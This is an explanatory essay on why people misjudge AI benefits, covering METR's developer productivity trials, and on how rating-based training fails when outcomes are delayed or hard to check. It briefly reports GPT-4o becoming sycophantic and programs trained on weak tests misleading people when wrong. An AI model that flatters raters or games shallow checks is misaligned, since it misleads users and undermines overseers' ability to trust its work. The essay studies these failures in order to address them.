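Even people who have experienced an outcome can misjudge it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 16 software developers by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

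Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

Suppose a task takes a developer 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. If the developer knows it took 119 minutes but thinks AI saved 20%, they must believe it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI. Doing the task with AI doesn't show how long it would have taken without it, so hindsight alone could not correct this mistake.

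The slowdown is not a reliable guide to more recent tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. With AI, developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time on tasks and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect.

These results are hard to interpret because some tasks were missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much faster.

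People still report much larger benefits. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates were lower for how much AI increased the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured benefits. Most people METR emailed did not respond, so the survey may not be representative.

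### Longer tasks and later outcomes

Delayed outcomes matter more as AI systems take on longer work. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete about half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person around 12 hours. These tasks are tidier than most real work, but one developer in METR's second trial said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

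A rater with ten minutes can't properly check 12 hours of work. Suppose a project involves 50 decisions, each with a 2% chance of a serious mistake. About 64% of such projects will contain at least one such mistake. If the rater has time to check only five decisions at random, she has a 10% chance of examining any particular mistake, and she has to judge the other 45 decisions by how they look.

Some mistakes will also appear only after she has finished. For example, a program may work today but be difficult to change next year. Liang and colleagues could train their small chatbots in one or two days, so even a month's wait for real outcomes would have made each round of training many times longer.

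### What could the remedies repair?

Delaying ratings until users know how an answer turned out supplies the missing outcome feedback. After an update made GPT‑4o sycophantic, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was changing how it used feedback, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Delayed ratings should work best when the outcome is known within days or weeks, such as whether instructions for mending a tap worked.

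Delayed ratings can also have missing cases. Suppose that 1,000 people follow a chatbot's advice and it works for 600 of them. A month later, half of those 600 answer a survey, but only a fifth of the other 400 do. The company receives 300 good reports and 80 bad ones, and concludes that the advice worked for 79% of people, when the true figure is 60%.

For some questions, no practical delay is long enough. In Liang and colleagues' model, a consequence counts for less the later it comes, by a factor of γ for each step of time. After *N* steps, the part of the possible difference between two answers that a rater has not yet seen is at most

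$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

of the total. If γ is 0.9 a month, waiting a year leaves up to 25% unseen. If γ is 0.99, it leaves up to 88%. The higher figure is more realistic for a choice of career, because people care about later years almost as much as about next month.

Simulating outcomes removes the delay and prevents an answer from influencing the prediction of what will happen. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation therefore give the AI system no incentive to distort its answers. But training can still favour actions whose simulated outcomes are too favourable. If ten pieces of advice are equally good and the simulation's errors follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring piece will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. As with simulations for people, somebody must already know the correct answer, which is possible for a television's resolution but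 not for the effects of a new policy in 20 years.

Rewards based on tests give fast, clear feedback that doesn't depend on a rater's impression. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the original reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests. When Wen and colleagues used the full set, averaging 34 tests per problem, the programs became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problems Chandna and colleagues found make the size of this benefit uncertain. Tests also leave some things unmeasured, such as whether a program was worth writing, and there is no equivalent test for advice about a moral conflict.

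An AI assistant can give raters better cues, for example by dividing a long project into parts, writing tests or pointing out errors that they would miss. Wen and colleagues note that most research on these methods has not checked whether they help with subtle, misleading errors. An assistant trained on the same kind of ratings may miss the same errors as the raters.

An assistant could point out that a chatbot's advice to the woman whose brother has started gambling again ignores his debts, but it could not find out whether the family will still be on good terms next year. If two raters disagree about whether she owes more to her brother or her parents, the assistant could explain each position, but somebody would still have to decide which answer to reward.
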